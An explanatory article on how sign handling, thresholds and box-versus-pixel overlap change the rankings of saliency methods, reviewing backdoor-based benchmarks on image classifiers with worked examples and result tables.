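# How Sign Handling, Thresholds and Box Overlap Change the Ranking of Saliency Methods

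## How a saliency map becomes a score and a rank

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array that scores each input feature of a machine-learning model by its importance to the model's output. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the map appears as a heatmap over the picture. People use these maps to find out what a model relies on. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) examined a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which showed that the model had learned a gender stereotype from its training images.

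Dozens of methods produce these maps, and they often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of a prediction stayed below 0.5. To decide which method to trust, researchers commonly test them on images where they already know which pixels a map should highlight, because someone planted a pattern that triggers a certain output or outlined the object or diseased tissue by hand. Those pixels form the ground-truth region. The researchers score each method by how well its map agrees with this region, then rank the methods by score.

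A saliency map is a grid of graded numbers, some of them negative, while the ground truth is a set of pixels, so someone has to choose how to make the two comparable. The protocol is the full set of choices that leads from a trained model and a saliency method to a benchmark score. A rank reversal occurs when a change of protocol swaps which of two methods scores higher, although the model and the methods stay the same. A published ranking may reflect the protocol as much as the methods.

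### Six methods and the signs of their scores

The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* divides saliency methods into two groups. Gradient-based methods compute the map from derivatives of the model's output, while perturbation-based methods alter parts of the input and compute it from how the output changes.

The plain gradient is one of the earliest gradient-based methods. For a class $c$ with score $S_c(x)$ on an image $x$, the map is $\partial S_c/\partial x$, which has one derivative per pixel and colour channel. A derivative is positive if a slight brightening would raise the score and negative if it would lower it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies the map as a linear approximation, since close to the image the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixels, with the derivatives as weights.

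These derivatives can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person, which may be why plain gradient maps tend to be noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) proposed adding random noise to many copies of the image, computing a gradient map for each and averaging the maps. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well for them, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies.

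Integrated Gradients addresses a different defect. A network's output may level off, so that the derivative at the image is zero even though the pixel mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore average the derivative of the output $F$ along the straight line from a baseline image $x'$, such as a black one, to the actual image:

$$\bar{g}_i = \int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(z(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x, \qquad \text{IG}_i = \bar{g}_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

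The point $z(t)$ moves from the baseline at $t = 0$ to the image at $t = 1$. The average derivative for pixel $i$ along this path is $\bar{g}_i$, and the pixel's score is that average times the change in the pixel. The scores of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Their one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, shows why averaging helps. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. On the path from 0 to 2 the derivative is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so Integrated Gradients gives $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in output.

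Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju and colleagues, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are small grids of activations. It averages the gradient over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and applies ReLU to the sum. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the original paper, and must be enlarged to the size of the image.

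Occlusion is the simplest perturbation-based method. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, so a low value in their maps marks an important place. Later users mostly turn this into a difference. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, for example, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) subtract the output with the feature set to zero from the output on the intact image.

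LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) cuts the image into super-pixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the class probability from which patches remain, with more weight on samples close to the original image. Each patch's score is its coefficient in that model. The number of patches depends on both the image and the segmentation algorithm, as *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains, so anyone who includes LIME in a benchmark has to choose a segmentation algorithm before scoring starts.

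| Method | Raw scores | What its inventors did with the sign on images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Signed | Took the absolute value |
| SmoothGrad | Signed, if the averaged gradients keep their signs | Let the choice depend on the dataset |
| Integrated Gradients | Signed | Showed both signs, in different colours, on a retinal image |
| Grad-CAM | Zero or positive | Removed negatives with ReLU, inside the method |
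| Occlusion | Signed, once expressed as a drop in output | Plotted the class probability itself |
| LIME | Signed | Highlighted the positive super-pixels only |

An absolute score is a signed score with its plus or minus sign removed. As the table shows, there was never a common convention for benchmarks to follow.

The scores also don't all measure the same quantity. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where the investor has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, 10 against 1.05, which correctly shows where the next dollar should go. Multiplying each gradient by its input ranks the first higher, \$105,000 against \$10,000, which correctly shows where the capital came from. Scoring these rankings against a single ground-truth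 region will reward one and penalise the other, even though both are correct.

### From a trained model to a rank

A protocol begins before there is any map, with the choice of the output to explain. One candidate is the logit, the raw class score. The other is the probability, which the softmax function produces from all the logits together. Simonyan and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues used logits; Zeiler and Fergus used probabilities, as did Ribeiro and colleagues. The difference can reach the sign. The derivative of the probability $P_c$ is

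$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where the sum is the average of the derivatives of all the logits, weighted by the probabilities of their classes. A pixel that raises the logit of the class in question therefore lowers its probability whenever that average is larger than the class's own derivative. With two classes at probability 0.5 each, and derivatives of +1 for the class in question and +3 for the rival, the logit map shows +1 at that pixel and the probability map shows −0.5. Simonyan and colleagues had a related reason for preferring logits when they synthesised images to fit a class: an optimiser can push a probability up merely by pushing the other classes down.

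The next step is to compute the map, which requires choosing settings. For occlusion, Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settled on 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. For SmoothGrad, one choice is whether to average signed or absolute gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging signed gradients gives the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while averaging absolute gradients does not give the gradient of any smoothed model. If the derivative at a pixel is +1 in half of the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. The pixel then appears irrelevant in one map and highly salient in the other, although both maps are called SmoothGrad.

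A colour image has three values per pixel, so a gradient map does too. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude of the three, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues aggregated over the channels. Suppose the derivatives at a pixel are +0.6, −0.5 and −0.2. The largest magnitude is 0.6. If the channels are summed instead, the order of operations also matters. Adding them first gives −0.1, which has an absolute value of 0.1, while taking the absolute values first and then adding gives 1.3, thirteen times as much.

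The next step is sign handling, and three treatments are common: keep the signs and look for the highest values, set the negatives to zero, or take absolute values. Absolute values merge evidence for the class with evidence against it, so Ancona and colleagues left absolute-gradient maps out of their comparison. An argument for absolute values, at least with gradients, is that a negative derivative may only mean that the pixel helps by being dark. Selvaraju and colleagues measured the effect of sign handling on Grad-CAM. On ImageNet's validation images, its top-1 localisation error was 59.65 per cent, and removing the final ReLU raised it to 74.98. Taking absolute values of the gradients inside the method gave an error of 58.19, slightly better than the original, although Selvaraju and colleagues thought those maps looked a bit worse. They also noted that most ImageNet images contain a single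 class, so the test could rarely penalise a map for marking the wrong object.

The sign of a score can matter within a single region. In a retinal image from Sundararajan and colleagues, whose network graded diabetic eye disease, Integrated Gradients gave positive scores to the rims of the lesions and negative scores to the interiors. If the ground truth is the whole lesion, a protocol that discards negative scores can recover only the rim, while one that takes absolute values can recover the interior too.

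Normalisation puts maps from different methods on one scale, usually 0 to 1. The simplest method is to divide by the maximum, but gradient maps tend to contain a few pixels with far larger values than the rest, and one such pixel can push all the others towards zero. If one pixel has a value of 10 and the rest have a value of 1, a cut-off at half of the maximum selects only that pixel. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to prevent this. They meant the cap for display, and it causes a problem in scoring because it gives the top 1 per cent of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, the same value.

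The protocol then selects a region. A fixed threshold selects every pixel of the normalised map that scores above a cut-off, which is the same for every map, so the selection can be any size. Top-M selection takes the M highest-scoring pixels, with M usually the size of the ground-truth region, so the selection is the same size for every method. A rescaling that preserves the ranking of the pixels can change what a threshold selects, but not what top-M selects. Ties are the main weakness of top-M. LIME gives every pixel in a super-pixel the same score, and *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes a default of 50 super-pixels per image, or roughly 1,000 pixels each at 224 by 224. If the ground truth is a planted pattern of 100 pixels, the top 100 all come from one super-pixel, and which of its tied pixels are selected may depend only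 on the sorting routine.

Some protocols then draw a box. Selvaraju and colleagues kept every pixel above 15 per cent of the maximum and drew a rectangle round the largest connected segment. Simonyan and colleagues had earlier used a longer procedure. They treated pixels above the 95th percentile of the map as examples of foreground and those below the 30th as background, used a colour-segmentation algorithm to extend the two groups to the rest of the image, and boxed the largest connected piece of foreground. They extended the groups because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, in which case thresholding alone would miss the rest.

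With a selected region $S$ and a ground-truth region $G$ in hand, the overlap takes one line. Writing $|\cdot|$ for the number of pixels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S \cup G|}$$

Precision is the share of the selection that lies in the ground truth, and recall is the share of the ground truth that the selection covers. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the selection and the ground truth share, divided by the total area they cover together. It falls when either precision or recall falls, since $1/\text{IoU} = 1/\text{precision} + 1/\text{recall} - 1$. Pixel IoU uses the selected pixels, and box IoU uses rectangles drawn round them.

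All of these measures assume that the model uses the ground-truth region and nothing else. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted this for boxes drawn by hand around objects. In their image of a cabbage butterfly, the attribution also fell on the leaf, which a network may well use. A box score would count the attribution on the leaf as an error of the saliency method. Planted patterns reduce this problem because the researcher has reason to think the model depends on the pattern, but the researcher still has to make the other choices.

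Finally, the protocol averages the scores over images and ranks the methods. The way it combines the scores can change the ranking. Suppose one method has an IoU of 1 on half of the images and 0 on the rest, and another has 0.45 on every image. The first ranks higher on mean IoU, 0.50 to 0.45. If the benchmark instead counts the share of images with an IoU of at least 0.4, the second ranks higher, 100 per cent to 50 per cent.

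### A worked example on 36 pixels

A small constructed example shows that rankings can reverse, but not how often this happens with real maps. The image has 6 rows and 6 columns, and the ground truth is the square in rows 3–4 and columns 3–4. Method A is a gradient map with strong scores of mixed sign inside the square and two weaker stray pixels in opposite corners. Method B is an all-positive occlusion map that extends one pixel past the right edge of the square and is faint in the lower row.

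```
Method A (gradient)                 Method B (occlusion)
     1    2    3    4    5    6          1    2    3    4    5    6
1    0    0    0    0    0 +0.6     1    0    0    0    0    0    0
2    0    0    0    0    0    0     2    0    0    0    0    0    0
3    0    0 +1.0 -0.9    0    0     3    0    0  1.0  0.9  0.8    0
4    0    0 -0.8 +0.7    0    0     4    0    0  0.4  0.3    0    0
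5    0    0    0    0    0    0     5    0    0    0    0    0    0
6 +0.5    0    0    0    0    0     6    0    0    0    0    0    0
```

Both maps peak at 1.0, so dividing by the maximum leaves them unchanged. A threshold here selects every pixel at or above the cut-off.

| Scores | Selection | Overlap | IoU of A | IoU of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Top 4 | Pixels | 0.33 | 0.60 | B |
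| Absolute | Top 4 | Pixels | 1.00 | 0.60 | A |
| Absolute | Threshold 0.5 | Pixels | 0.67 | 0.40 | A |
| Absolute | Threshold 0.25 | Pixels | 0.67 | 0.80 | B |
| Absolute | Threshold 0.5 | Box | 0.11 | 0.40 | B |

Changing only the sign rule moves A from second place to first. With signs kept, the four highest values in A are +1.0, +0.7, +0.6 and +0.5. Two of them lie in the square and two are the strays, so the selected pixels and the square share 2 pixels out of a union of 6. With signs removed, the four highest values fill the square exactly, and A scores 1.00. B has no negative values, so it shares 3 pixels out of a union of 5 under both rules.

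With absolute scores, changing the threshold can reverse the ranking. At 0.5, A selects its six non-zero pixels, four of them correct. B selects the three bright pixels of row 3, two of them correct, and misses the lower row. Both have a precision of 0.67, but A ranks higher because its recall is 1.00 against B's 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 leaves A's selection unchanged and adds B's two faint pixels, both correct. B now has four correct pixels out of five selected and overtakes A.

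With the threshold back at 0.5, we can score the smallest box around the selected pixels instead of the pixels themselves. A's stray pixels are at opposite corners of the image, so its box covers the whole image and its score is 4/36, or 0.11. B's three pixels already form a rectangle, so its score doesn't change. A loses first place, even though the maps and the selected pixels are the same as before.

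A's scores at the 0.5 cut-off depend on whether a pixel exactly at the cut-off is selected. One stray pixel in A has a value of exactly 0.5, so a protocol that selects only pixels strictly above the cut-off drops it. A then scores 0.80 on pixels and 0.25 on the box, and all three reversals remain.

The choices also interact, so changing one reverses the order only under some settings of the others. At a threshold of 0.25, B leads whether the scores are signed (0.80 to 0.33) or absolute (0.80 to 0.67). With the top four absolute scores, A leads on both pixels and boxes (1.00 to 0.67 on boxes). A researcher who varies one choice while holding the others at a single setting may therefore see no reversal and wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't affect the ranking.

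Details that papers seldom spell out can change the scores just as much. Rescaling A's signed map to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold moves its zeros up to 0.47. A threshold of 0.25 then selects 34 of the 36 pixels, all but the two strong negatives inside the square, and the IoU falls to 0.06. At a threshold of 0.5, drawing the box round the largest connected segment, as Selvaraju and colleagues did, instead of round everything selected leaves out the stray pixels. A's box then fits the square exactly, and A is ahead again by 1.00 to 0.40.

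## The first backdoor benchmark and its boxes around detected edges

Much of the argument over signs, thresholds and boxes goes back to one benchmark. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) compared seven saliency methods on image classifiers that contained a backdoor. A backdoored model gives a chosen output whenever the input contains a planted pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) presented a revised version under the same title at KDD, a data-mining conference.

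The first backdoor benchmark was meant to provide correct answers for testing saliency methods without relying on human judgement. People who grade heatmaps or draw boxes around objects work slowly and may be biased. Tests that delete the highlighted pixels give the model images unlike its training data, and retraining the model to correct for this takes a lot of computing time.

A trigger avoids both problems. In the first benchmark's opening example, adding a yellow square to the bottom right corner of a photograph of a harvester in a field changes the model's answer to "tench", a kind of fish. The square is the only difference between the two images, so it caused the change, and a good map of the altered image should highlight it. The map in the example highlighted the hay. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) later used triggers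 too, again because a backdoored model's output has a known cause.

The argument depends on the backdoor working, and it mostly did. With a 20×20-pixel trigger in the corner, the ResNet-50 network assigned all the altered images to the chosen class. It still classified 72 per cent of clean images correctly, compared with 76 per cent before the backdoor. This shows only that the trigger as a whole changes the output, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that the model may not use every pixel of it.

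### From a heatmap to a rectangle

Lin and colleagues start with a saliency map of an image that contains the trigger and apply the Canny edge detector, a 1986 algorithm for finding outlines in pictures. The detector blurs the map slightly to suppress noise, measures how steeply the values change at each pixel, and thins the result to lines along the steepest places. It then keeps strong edges and any weaker ones that connect to them, a step called hysteresis. Lin and colleagues draw the smallest rectangle that contains every detected edge, compute its IoU with a rectangle around the true trigger, and average the IoU over the test images.

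An edge detector responds to changes in a map's values, regardless of how high the values are. If a map has a block of uniformly high values, the detector finds edges only at the block's rim, but the rectangle around them also covers the middle. If the map has a broad, smooth bump, as Grad-CAM's maps often do, the edge lies partway down the slope, so the rectangle is wider than the peak.

Edge detection needs a threshold for how steep a change must be to count as an edge, and Lin and colleagues don't report the value they used. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024), which criticises this pipeline and proposes corrections, describes an additional first step in which a preset cut-off turns the map into a mask of zeros and ones. Neither version of *What Do You See?* mentions this step. The KDD version describes the same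 edge detection and rectangle as the 2020 version and reports identical IoU figures. It mainly clarifies the explanations, for instance by stating which test images counted.

### Putting the original pixels back

Two other measures use the original photograph. Lin and colleagues replace everything inside the detected rectangle with the original pixels and call the result the recovered image. If $x_i$ is the original image, $\hat{x}_i$ the recovered one, $y_i$ the correct class, $F$ the backdoored model's answer and $N$ the number of images, then

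$$\text{recovering rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F(\hat{x}_i) = y_i\big], \qquad \text{recovering difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i\rVert_0}{\lVert x_i\rVert_0}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero values. The recovering rate is the share of recovered images that the model classifies correctly (higher is better). The recovering difference is roughly the share of the image that remains altered (lower is better). The recovering rate is a sensible measure because, if the model depends on only part of the trigger, a rectangle over that part may have a low IoU and still undo the misclassification.

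Neither measure penalises a rectangle for being too large. A rectangle around the whole image restores the whole original, so it gets a perfect recovering rate of 1 and recovering difference of 0. Its IoU with a 20×20 trigger would be 0.008 on a 224×224 image, the usual input size for these networks.

The recovering difference also depends on the size of the trigger. A 20×20 trigger covers 0.8 per cent of such an image and a 60×60 trigger covers 7.2 per cent, so a method that misses half of each gets a difference about nine times as large on the bigger one. The measure would therefore rise with trigger size even if the methods did equally well at every size, but Lin and colleagues took the rise as a sign that the methods detect large triggers poorly.

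### Results on 36 models

Lin and colleagues put backdoors into 36 models with three architectures, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, trained on the ImageNet photo collection. In 18 of the models, the trigger was a single grey square, 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at random positions. The other 18 each had eight triggers, each leading to a different class. These triggers differed in colour, texture or shape. The shapes were the letters A to H, according to the instructions for the benchmark's code, yslin013's *evalxai*. From a test set of 100 ImageNet images, they kept those that the model classified correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it.

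The seven methods were the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and feature ablation. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that sets negative signals to zero as they pass back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. Feature ablation divides the image into fixed square groups of pixels and alters one group at a time.

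No method was best overall on IoU. Across the 18 models with a single trigger, each of the seven methods had the highest IoU at least once, and Guided Grad-CAM had it most often, on five models. LIME had the highest or joint highest recovering rate on 14 of the 18 models with eight triggers. Lin and colleagues conclude that only one method, a model-agnostic one, can uncover the entire trigger. This conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure, since LIME had the highest IoU on only two of the 36 models.

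The conflict between the two measures is sharpest for ResNet-50 with a 20×20 trigger in the corner:

| Method | Box IoU | Recovering rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Occlusion | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Plain gradient | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Grad-CAM ranks last by IoU but first by recovering rate. Lin and colleagues explain that its detected region on ResNet-50 covered the trigger completely, so restoring those pixels always removed it. The region was also much too big. A rectangle that contains a 20×20 trigger and has an IoU of 0.16 is about 50 pixels wide. Much of the excess comes from Grad-CAM's coarse resolution. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has only 7×7 cells for a 224×224 image, so each cell spans 32 pixels, and even a rectangle the size of one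 cell could have an IoU of at most 0.39.

The coarseness matters less with larger triggers. Grad-CAM's IoU on ResNet-50 rose to 0.59 for the 40×40 corner trigger and 0.74 for the 60×60 one, where it ranked first of the seven methods after ranking last for the smallest trigger. Each trigger size needed its own backdoored model, however.

A low IoU can also mean that the rectangle is too small. On VGG-16 with a 40×40 corner trigger, Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.17, almost the same as in the table, but its recovering rate was 0.13. Grad-CAM highlighted only a small area inside the trigger, and the rest of the trigger still activated the backdoor. IoU alone can't distinguish these failures, which is a good reason to report the recovering rate as well.

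Small gaps in these figures mean little. Grad-CAM's lead over feature ablation in recovering rate, 1.00 to 0.99, is a difference of one image. Some rows appear to use very few images. For VGG-16 with letter-shaped triggers at random positions, every recovering rate is 0.25, 0.75 or 1.00, which is what four images would produce. The corresponding rates for ResNet-50 are all multiples of one seventh. Guided backpropagation's IoU of 0.75 in that VGG-16 row is the highest for any model with eight triggers, but it should probably be given little weight.

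### Why occlusion did better in the corner

On VGG-16 with a 60×60 trigger, the position of the trigger nearly turned the IoU ranking upside down:

| Method | Trigger in corner | Trigger at random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Feature ablation | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Plain gradient | 0.27 | 0.47 |
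| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Lin and colleagues attribute occlusion's drop to its windows, which move across the image in fixed steps. Suppose the windows are 60 pixels wide and start at every multiple of 60. If a 60×60 trigger lines up with this grid, a single window covers it completely. The output then changes sharply, the map highlights that window, and the IoU is 1.

A trigger shifted by 30 pixels both horizontally and vertically lies across four windows, each of which hides only a quarter of it. If hiding a quarter is enough to weaken the backdoor, the map highlights all four windows, and the rectangle around them is 120 pixels wide, with an IoU of 0.25. If the backdoor still works with the remaining three quarters, the output barely changes at any of the four positions, and the trigger hardly shows up on the map. Smaller steps would reduce the problem by making the windows overlap.

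For occlusion on this model, the recovering rate was 0.09 with triggers at random positions, so restoring the pixels in the rectangle rarely undid the misclassification. This suggests that in most images the rectangle missed much or all of the trigger.

The other models support the explanation. They form 18 pairs that differ only in whether the trigger is in the corner or at random positions. Occlusion had a higher IoU for the corner trigger in 17 of these pairs, compared with only 8 for the plain gradient, which has no windows. The exception for occlusion was ResNet-50 with a 20×20 trigger, where its IoU rose from 0.50 in the corner to 0.68 at random positions.

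Lin and colleagues trained separate models for corner and random triggers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the windows. A model that has to recognise a trigger anywhere may use different features of it, which could explain why the gradient methods improved on VGG-16. Because the models differ, the change of order isn't strictly a rank reversal either. Lin and colleagues ran every method with its default settings and say that other settings might give better results, particularly for occlusion and feature ablation. The 0.10 therefore measures occlusion with one choice of window and step.

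### How a rectangle changes the score

The rectangle has two opposite effects. Stray marks stretch it, as in the 36-pixel example, and some simple geometry shows how the damage depends on the size of the trigger. Suppose a map marks a square trigger of side $a$ perfectly, with the trigger in the bottom right corner of the image. The map also has one small stray edge, $d$ pixels above the trigger and $d$ pixels to its left. The side of the rectangle becomes $a + d$, so

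$$\text{box IoU} = \frac{a^2}{(a+d)^2}$$

A stray edge 40 pixels away from a 20×20 trigger lowers the box IoU from 1 to 0.11. With a 60×60 trigger, the same stray edge lowers it to 0.36, so the same error reduces the score more for small triggers. The pixel IoU would hardly change in either case, because the stray edge adds only a few pixels to the selection.

The opposite effect occurs when a map marks only the trigger's outline. A one-pixel-thick outline of a 60×60 square contains 236 of the square's 3,600 pixels, so the pixel IoU is 0.07. The box around that outline covers exactly the same area as the trigger, so the box IoU is 1.

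A box around the detected edges covers the whole trigger only if those edges span it. If the map marks just one side of a square trigger, the box is a thin strip. Lin and colleagues found that on VGG-16, as the trigger grew, the regions detected by the plain gradient surrounded only the trigger's edges. For corner triggers, the method's IoU fell from 0.54 at 20×20 to 0.27 at 60×60, and its recovering rate fell from 0.73 to 0.24. A box around the complete outline would have covered the whole trigger, so the map must have marked only part of the outline in many images.

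Plain gradient maps are prone to both effects. They tend to have scattered noise, which stretches the rectangle, and they may trace edges, which the rectangle fills in. Occlusion maps consist of rectangular blocks, so a rectangle adds nothing to a single block. Grad-CAM usually produces one smooth patch with few stray pixels, so the rectangle adds only the corners (a circle fills 79 per cent of the square around it). When LIME highlights two separate super-pixels, the rectangle also includes everything between them.

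Guided Grad-CAM suits this scoring unusually well because multiplying by the Grad-CAM map removes stray marks outside the Grad-CAM patch and keeps the fine lines inside it. The rectangle then fills in the space between those lines, and few stray marks are left to enlarge it. On average, its IoU was 73 per cent higher than Grad-CAM's and 6 per cent higher than guided backpropagation's. Lin and colleagues say the combination locates the relevant region precisely on VGG-16. Part of its lead may come from the rectangle, but this can't be checked from their tables because they contain no pixel IoU.

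The ground truth is also a rectangle, so a map that marks only the strokes of a letter-shaped trigger gets the same score as one that marks the whole square around it. Lin and colleagues note that their procedure can handle only one trigger per image, because if a map correctly marked two, the procedure would draw a single rectangle across both. They planned to replace the edge detector with an object detector such as YOLO, which can draw several boxes.

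## Three corrections to the backdoor benchmark

Ya and colleagues scored seven saliency methods twice on the same backdoored models and got very different rankings. When they used their reconstruction of Lin and colleagues' pipeline, which draws a rectangle around detected edges, LIME tied with Grad-CAM for last place. After they changed three scoring steps, LIME came first. This is a rank reversal in the strict sense, because only the scoring changed.

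The test used eight ResNet-18 networks. Four classified CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels wide, and four classified traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. The trigger was a white 3×3 square or a compass-like pattern, either in the lower right corner or at random positions. Ya and colleagues planted it in 5 per cent of the training images and scored each method on 100 test images.

### What they changed

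Ya and colleagues first change how the benchmark handles signs. They say the earlier benchmark took absolute values of the gradients for some methods and kept the signs for others. They take absolute values for all methods, because negative influences on the output matter as well as positive ones. The 2020 paper by Lin and colleagues doesn't mention absolute values, so the inconsistency may have come from software defaults. Lin and colleagues used PyTorch with default settings but don't name the attribution library they used. In Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, the plain gradient method returns absolute values unless the user asks for signs. A uniform rule treats all methods alike, though other rules are also defensible.

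The next change replaces the preset cut-off, which affects images differently even when the method is the same. Suppose two maps are both 1 on the trigger, but the background is 0.2 in one and 0.6 in the other. A cut-off of 0.5 selects only the trigger in the first map and the entire image in the second. Ya and colleagues instead select the top M pixels, where M is the number of pixels in the trigger.

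Finally, they drop the edge detector and the rectangle and compute IoU directly from the selected pixels. They argue that a rectangle misrepresents triggers with complicated shapes. For example, a triangle of nine pixels, in rows of one, three and five, fills 60 per cent of the 3×5 rectangle around it, so a rectangle that encloses it exactly would have an IoU of only 0.60 with the triangle's pixels. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing a rectangle around the true trigger too. Ya and colleagues describe the old score as a comparison between the rectangle and the trigger's pixels, so their reconstruction may give such shapes lower scores than the original did.

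### Scores and ranks before and after

Each IoU in this table is an average over the four triggers, calculated from the scores Ya and colleagues report. The ranks are averages they report themselves, with 1 as the best. Figures before the arrows use the old scoring, and those after use the corrected scoring.

| Method | CIFAR-10 IoU | CIFAR-10 rank | GTSRB IoU | GTSRB rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
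| LIME | 0.05 → 0.98 | 6.25 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 0.94 | 6.50 → 1.25 |
| Occlusion | 0.39 → 0.76 | 1.50 → 2.00 | 0.46 → 0.77 | 2.50 → 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 0.31 → 0.51 | 2.50 → 3.00 | 0.44 → 0.62 | 2.25 → 2.75 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.26 → 0.27 | 3.25 → 4.50 | 0.27 → 0.20 | 3.75 → 5.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.30 → 0.27 | 3.00 → 4.75 | 0.28 → 0.21 | 3.75 → 4.50 |
| Plain gradient | 0.17 → 0.27 | 5.25 → 4.75 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 2.75 → 4.50 |
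| Grad-CAM | 0.03 → 0.00 | 6.25 → 7.00 | 0.05 → 0.00 | 6.50 → 7.00 |

LIME accounts for most of the change in the rankings. Occlusion lost first place on CIFAR-10 even though its IoU nearly doubled. Grad-CAM did worse than chance. Nine pixels picked at random from a CIFAR-10 image would have an average IoU of about 0.005 with a nine-pixel trigger.

Ya and colleagues argue that the corrected scoring is more faithful because its rankings agree across datasets. The plain gradient's average rank differed by 2.5 places between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB under the old scoring, and differs by 0.25 under the corrected one. But agreement across datasets is weak evidence of correctness. The old scoring also ranked LIME similarly on both datasets, at 6.25 and 6.50, and both ranks were wrong if the corrected ranking is right.

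The "before" figures for LIME also differ greatly from those in the original benchmark. Lin and colleagues reported IoUs between 0.13 and 0.70, whereas the reconstruction gave IoUs between 0.002 and 0.184. The original images were seven times as wide, with triggers at least 20 pixels across, so some of the drop may come from running a pipeline designed for large photographs on very small images. The reversal holds for these eight models, but it doesn't show that LIME would have moved from last to first in the original study.

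LIME's "after" figures may also overstate its performance. All the pixels in a super-pixel get the same score, so LIME can reliably pick out nine trigger pixels only if one or more super-pixels fit the trigger almost exactly. A patch of uniform white is easy for a segmentation algorithm to isolate, but a trigger that blended into its surroundings might not be.

Feature ablation's score depends on fit in a similar way. Ya and colleagues also tried square triggers of other sizes, and the method's IoU on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.49 at 3×3 to 0.98 at 4×4, then fell to 0.67 at 5×5. On GTSRB it went from 0.42 to 1.00 to 0.52, and at 4×4 feature ablation overtook LIME. This is what would happen if the method's fixed groups of pixels were 4×4 squares and the 4×4 trigger coincided with one of them. Changing the trigger's shape to a nine-pixel pencil or triangle had less effect. On CIFAR-10, occlusion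 and feature ablation swapped second and third place, and on GTSRB the order didn't change.

Another oddity in the corrected scores is that the plain gradient and guided backpropagation have exactly the same IoU for every trigger, although guided backpropagation is supposed to discard negative signals. According to Captum's documentation, guided backpropagation doesn't alter the gradients properly when a network calls ReLU as a function instead of including it as a module. If that happened here, the "guided" maps are plain gradient maps. The two sets of maps would then match once both used absolute values, and could have differed before only because one kept its signs.

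This is conjecture, but if it is right, comparing the old scores for the two methods accidentally measures the effect of the sign rule alone. If the plain gradient was also the one with absolute values, as in Captum's default, keeping the signs would have raised the average IoU on CIFAR-10 from 0.17 to 0.30 and improved the average rank by more than two places. On GTSRB, it would have lowered the IoU from 0.32 to 0.28 and worsened the average rank by one place.

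### Which correction mattered most

Ya and colleagues say that the threshold correction generally has the largest effect of the three. Their main comparison can't show this because it applies all three corrections at once, and they don't report scores for each correction separately. For LIME, however, a calculation from their figures supports the claim.

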